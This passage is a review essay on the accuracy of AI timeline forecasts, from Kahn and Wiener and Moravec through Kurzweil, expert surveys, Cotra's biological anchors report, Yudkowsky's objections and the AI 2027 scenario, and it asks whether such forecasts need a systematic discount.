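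The AI forecasts failed in the field where Kahn and Wiener did best, but Kahn and Wiener's successes were mostly products that needed cheaper and faster electronics. Moravec's 1978 forecast in *The Endless Frontier*, that a trillion operations per second would cost $10 million by the start of the new century, also came close. He and Jastrow wrongly expected machine intelligence to arrive with the hardware.

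In Muehlhauser's view, Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, though it is not obvious that they expected that many to come true, and they said elsewhere that the book was not an attempt to predict. But they called another 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range is five to one in favour, or an 83% chance, so they must have given the 100 "very likely" innovations a higher chance than that. Fewer than half of these came true. In ordinary quizzes, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70 to 80% of the time.

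Other futurists have done no better. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded several well-known futurists and found that Patrick Dixon was right about 10% of the time and that most of Alvin Toffler's predictions were too vague to score.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Nobody knows whether 45% is a good result, because nobody in 1967 asked a group of ordinary engineers to judge the same list. The lack of such a comparison is one of seven obstacles Muehlhauser listed in his 2019 study of long-range forecasts.

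Vague wording was the most common problem in checking these forecasts. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It is harder to judge a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The chess computer Deep Blue might qualify, since people once thought of chess as a test of high intelligence, but it might also be that no machine built by 2000 does. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the records are poor. When researchers tested a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

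Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely stated their confidence as a number and often had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody planned to check their answers. The studies could seldom show why some forecasts turned out better than others. It was unclear how far the results applied to the forecasts he needed to make for a grant-making organisation.

He commissioned a study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, to check at least 400 forecasts, but found its results difficult to learn from too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running project on expert political judgement avoided many of these problems and included forecasts up to 25 years ahead. But when Tetlock published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

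The lack of a baseline is a particular problem for AI forecasts. Someone who knew nothing about computers could have answered "not yet" to every forecast with a date before 2012 and had a perfect record, better than any expert's. The same rule would fail in the year machines matched human intelligence, when the answer mattered most, and no one could predict that failure from the rule's record.

### More recent collections

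Newer studies rely more on surveys, which reduce the bias from people choosing to publish. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered a survey that Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues reported in a journal in October 2025. The respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. The team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this does not remove the bias from optimists choosing to work on AI.

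The date was thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey, so the horizon fell from 38 years to 24 in one year. If AI were always the same distance away, the date would have moved one year later. The new horizon is close to twenty years again, though.

A review by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, compares forecasts from several groups. The organisation argues that people building the newest systems are probably too optimistic but still worth listening to, because they know the technology best and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

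*2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, is a hand-compiled list of dated claims about AI, meant for readers to check later. One reader preferred it to the lists on prediction markets because someone had selected the entries. That selection makes the list more interesting to read but less reliable as a sample of what people believe.

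## Errors that recur in later forecasts

Several people who forecast AI after 1990 tried not to repeat the mistakes of Good, Jastrow and Moravec. Some mistakes, such as naming a single year, were easy to avoid, but it was much harder to account for software in a forecast.

### Relying on hardware

Jastrow expected a computer with the brain's power to have the brain's intelligence as well. Fifteen years later Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, reasoned in much the same way. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, basing this "largely" on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

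Vinge was more careful than Jastrow about software. He thought writing the programs would be tricky and involve many false starts, so thinking machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. But he did not estimate how long the false starts would last. Moravec, whose forecast depended on software keeping pace, had not estimated how long the software would take either.

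Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. If programs take longer than hardware, thinking machines could easily arrive after 2032. Yet Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now. He also thought that computer networks, or people closely linked to computers, might reach it first, which could justify the earlier limit.

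The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied even more on hardware. In 2001 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023 (Yudkowsky 2021, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*). Even the hardware fell short of his forecast, since a graphics card at about that price in 2023 performed roughly 10^14 operations per second.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that by 2029 researchers will have worked out how the brain functions and used that knowledge to build an AI that can pass as human. His $20,000 bet with Kapor is based on this forecast. Neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do it. Kurzweil replied that accelerating progress would remove the obstacles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He may well win the bet, since language models already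 converse fluently. Even then, his forecast would have been largely wrong about the method, because nobody built these models by copying the brain's design.

### Vague targets and single dates

Evans's prediction of "substantial and dramatic advances" in AI was so vague that it could hardly fail to come true. Many of the forecasts for 2009 that Kurzweil published in 1999 are also vague. He counted 108 forecasts for that year and judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", a success rate of 94%.

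John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined some of Kurzweil's defences for IEEE Spectrum. Kurzweil had predicted glasses that would project images into the wearer's eyes. He counted this as correct because such glasses existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and insisted that they were, although they were still a niche product. Rennie found that Kurzweil read his own predictions literally or loosely depending on which reading helped him.

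A vague target can distort a survey too. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2061. She also asked the similar-sounding question of when machines would be able to do this for every occupation, and the median was 2138. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander (2023) suggests that most of the researchers had never thought the question through and made up an answer on the spot. If so, neither date is much evidence of what they expected.

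Good's 1962 forecast gave a single year, 1978, rather than a range. At nineteen, Yudkowsky also gave a single year, calling 2020 the "most realistic estimate" for an AI that would improve itself beyond human control, and he predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He acknowledged the forecast in 2021 at Muehlhauser's prompting, but did not want to use his own mistake as an argument that nobody else could do better. Vinge gave a range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years.

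A range helps only if it is wide enough. Grace repeated her survey in 2022, and AI had already reached nine of the listed milestones or reached them soon after. Eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range.

### Judging difficulty by what people find hard

Simon took success in chess and logic, which people find difficult, as a sign that machines would soon manage everything else. The researchers in Grace's 2016 survey made a similar mistake about particular tasks. Their median forecasts were 2020 for beating the best human players at Angry Birds, mid-2021 for folding laundry as well as the best humans, and 2066 for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal.

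When Alexander graded the list in 2023, no machine had managed the game or the laundry. By 2026, AI systems were proving many new theorems. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, treats the journal milestone as passed in spirit, though she concedes that AI agents may still write too badly to produce the paper themselves. By that judgement, the experts' forecast was forty years too late for the theorems and several years too early for the laundry.

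In the 2022 survey, the order in which experts expected machines to master the tasks was almost unrelated to the actual order. Alexander puts the correlation at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Cotra had a similar surprise. In January 2026 she gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance of organising a birthday party for about twenty children, including the invitations, food and piñata. Several systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, but by mid-August she had found no clear case of an AI organising such a party.

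### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky used the term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He had in mind systems that could do all the human work needed to speed up science.

Moravec had asked how much computing power a machine would need to run as fast as a brain. Cotra asked how much it would take to train the machine in the first place. Her main method had five steps:

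1. Estimate how many operations per second the finished system needs, using the brain as a guide.
2. Estimate how many examples it must learn from.
3. Estimate how long each example lasts, since a system that learns to plan may have to wait to find out whether a plan worked.
4. Multiply the three figures to get the total number of operations for training.
5. Work out when somebody could afford that many, allowing for cheaper computing, larger budgets and better algorithms.

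Suppose, for illustration, that the system needs 10^13 examples and 10^15 operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain.

| Length of each example | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| One second | 10^28 |
| One hour | About 4 × 10^31 |
| One year | About 3 × 10^35 |

A computer exactly as fast as the brain would need about 300,000 years to finish the smallest of these training runs. So a machine with hardware equivalent to the brain can still learn far too slowly to be practical. Moravec's calculation left out the computation needed for training. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train.

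Cotra used several estimates, which she called "anchors". They included the computing a human brain does in a lifetime and the total done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, which is more than 10^40 operations. According to Epoch AI, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

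In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford the training if budgets, prices and algorithms kept improving in the usual way. She left out events that might halt research, and warned that many of her inputs were uncertain. People who remember only "AGI around 2050" miss these conditions and the warning. Moravec's readers also missed a condition, the Apollo-scale programme, but that was because he left it out of his essay.

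### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was wrong and that Moravec's failure should have warned people against it. He wrote his critique as a series of mostly imaginary conversations and invented the lines for Moravec and Open Philanthropy.

Yudkowsky argued that the date when machines match human intelligence depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, which Yudkowsky argued was not enough to predict a date.

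Yudkowsky also attacked the comparison with biology. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently. This is a good reason not to treat any estimate of the brain's computing power as a target, but it doesn't make the estimate worthless. A retina and an edge-finding program do the same job, so comparing how much computation they use for it is more informative than comparing how much power they draw.

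Yudkowsky's best argument is that estimates of the computing power needed to build a mind will tend to be too high if they start from today's methods, because the amount needed should fall as researchers find better ones. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at that rate, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched anything AI did in 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power, which he found absurd.

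Finally, he noted that Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away, as Platt would have predicted.

Karnofsky defended a more modest reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If training by brute force becomes affordable around 2050, transformative AI should arrive by about then, or sooner if somebody finds a better method. Yudkowsky's best argument does not undermine this reading, because it only moves the date earlier.

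The defence works only if brute-force training would succeed, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He suspected that the gains from scaling up GPT-3's design would stop not far beyond GPT-3. Progress since then is strong evidence against this, though companies have also changed how they train their models. Karnofsky's reading has a separate problem, because Cotra offered her median as a rough central estimate, not an outer limit.

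Karnofsky also denied that it was embarrassing to resemble Moravec. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level machines by about 2010 looked impressive next to the common view that AI was nowhere close. That judgment was generous at the time, since Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, but it looks more reasonable now.

### How Cotra's dates moved

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Under Platt's rule, that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away, the median would have moved two years later, to 2052.

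Her most important reason was that she had changed the target. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought it might be enough to automate most AI research, because that would quickly produce the other capabilities. Part of the ten-year shift therefore came from an easier target rather than faster progress.

By March 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research, without any people, by the end of that year. She thought it much more likely to happen within three to five years.

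In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's original forecast to one input, the growth rate of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the lower rate and less than 12 at the higher rate.

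Cotra came close on budgets and on the price of computing. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every sixteen months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve on a broad task than on a narrow one.

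Later work suggested that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements, and faster on hard ones. Cotra's model had assumed the opposite. She had written that she knew least about this part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had complained at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong parts.

Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander takes this as a good sign for the method, since it matches what many people in the field now expect. But their expectations rest on much the same trends, so they are not an independent check. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, so he already favoured early dates.

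Measurable growth in computing power has been a good guide to AI progress, as Cotra thought, and nobody has needed the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late and that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress looked wrong. Cotra gave a range of dates, but she put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those now commonly forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that this was partly because she used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

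### What the hardware forecasters got right

Moravec argued in the 1970s that AI researchers were failing because their computers were far too slow. Later progress did require far more computing power. AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 by a wide margin, and larger networks trained on more data have produced most of the important advances since.

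In 1962 Bernard Widrow of Stanford described a small neural network that learned from examples by adjusting 102 weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. He planned one with 1,500. In *AI: great expectations*, Brooks (1988) mocked the hopes people had attached to such networks. In 2025 he admitted that he had exaggerated Widrow's claims. He added that people now routinely talk to neural networks that write programs, but that this took decades of research and more than a billion times as many weights as Widrow had planned.

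A PDP-10 would have needed at least three billion years to do the 10^23 operations that went into training GPT-3. Even ASCI Red would have needed about three thousand years. So nobody in 1976 or 2000 could have tested what such a network can do. This supports Moravec much better than his own comparison with aeroplane engines, because the method existed in outline and researchers lacked the computing power to test it.

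Moravec's dates were still wrong. He counted the computing power needed to run a mind but not the much larger amount needed to train one. He also did not try to forecast improvements in algorithms, which mattered nearly as much as hardware. By Epoch's figures, added hardware multiplied effective compute by 3.6 a year and better algorithms multiplied it by 3.0, so algorithms accounted for almost half of the growth, measured in doublings.

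### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid skilled forecasters to predict scores on two difficult tests a year ahead. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

| Test | Best score at the start | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH (school mathematics competitions) | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

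The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower. His forecasts were much better the following year, when both results fell near the middle of his ranges.

A larger test had more mixed results. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasts had no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

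The AI forecasts were not very accurate in either direction. Prieto used a score on which zero means no better than spreading bets evenly over all the possible answers. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. He also doubted that some of the questions had much to do with AI. Those on computing power, for example, were mostly about TOP500 supercomputers, which people use mainly for scientific simulations.

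Researchers became more cautious just as progress sped up. In Grace's 2016 survey, Alexander counted six milestones that came sooner than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. In the 2022 survey, all nine came sooner. ChatGPT appeared about three months after that survey closed and reached five milestones that the experts had expected to take four to ten years. The experts also predicted that a program would play poker at championship level in 2027, although one had already done so in 2019.

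Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical predicted date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if people had given the same number of years both times.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found signs of the same caution in its own panel, saying that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's median of 2050 for AGI therefore looks late, but the benchmark results can't show how late, because forecasters most often guess too low on benchmarks, and a model can do well on them long before it can do a whole job.

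Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue, according to Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she expected the best model's 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought it would pass 100 hours. In August, after scoring her other milestones for the year with help from two AI models, she judged that they were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

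### AI 2027 and the case for a discount

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. In the scenario, an AI company has systems that outperform its best programmers by March 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the team's own follow-up, found that measures such as benchmark scores had advanced at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, such systems would arrive in early 2028.

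Kokotajlo had already moved his own forecast later, then partway back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. By August the project's forecasts were slightly earlier still.

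If forecasters have usually been too optimistic, the simplest correction is to multiply every predicted wait by the same factor. Doubling is a fair test, because Good's 1970 forecast needed a slightly larger factor.

| Forecast | Original date | Date with the wait doubled | What happened | Closer date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 2018 | Not built by late 2026 | Doubled |
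| Experts, 2016: high-school history essay | 2023 | 2030 | 2023 | Original |
| Experts, 2016: theorems for a top journal | 2066 | 2116 | About 2026 | Original |
| Experts, 2022: high-school history essay | 2025 | 2028 | 2023 | Original |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman programmer | March 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2028, at the pace so far | Neither |

Doubling the predicted time would have greatly improved the forecasts of human-level machine intelligence from the 1960s and 1970s, though Moravec's essay would still have been about thirty years too early. It would have made most of the recent forecasts worse. The 2016 experts were too early about as often as they were too late, so doubling would have made them too late more often than too early. In 2022, the experts' dates were already too late for all nine milestones that AI reached. Prieto found no overall bias that a discount would correct.

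This comparison is not quite a fair test of the discount, because the recent forecasts are mostly about single tasks a few years away, while the old ones were about a whole mind decades away. Nobody can yet score the recent forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. But doubling the thirty-year wait in Cotra's forecast, the most detailed of them, would have moved her date to 2080, whereas almost everything she has learned since has moved her estimate earlier.
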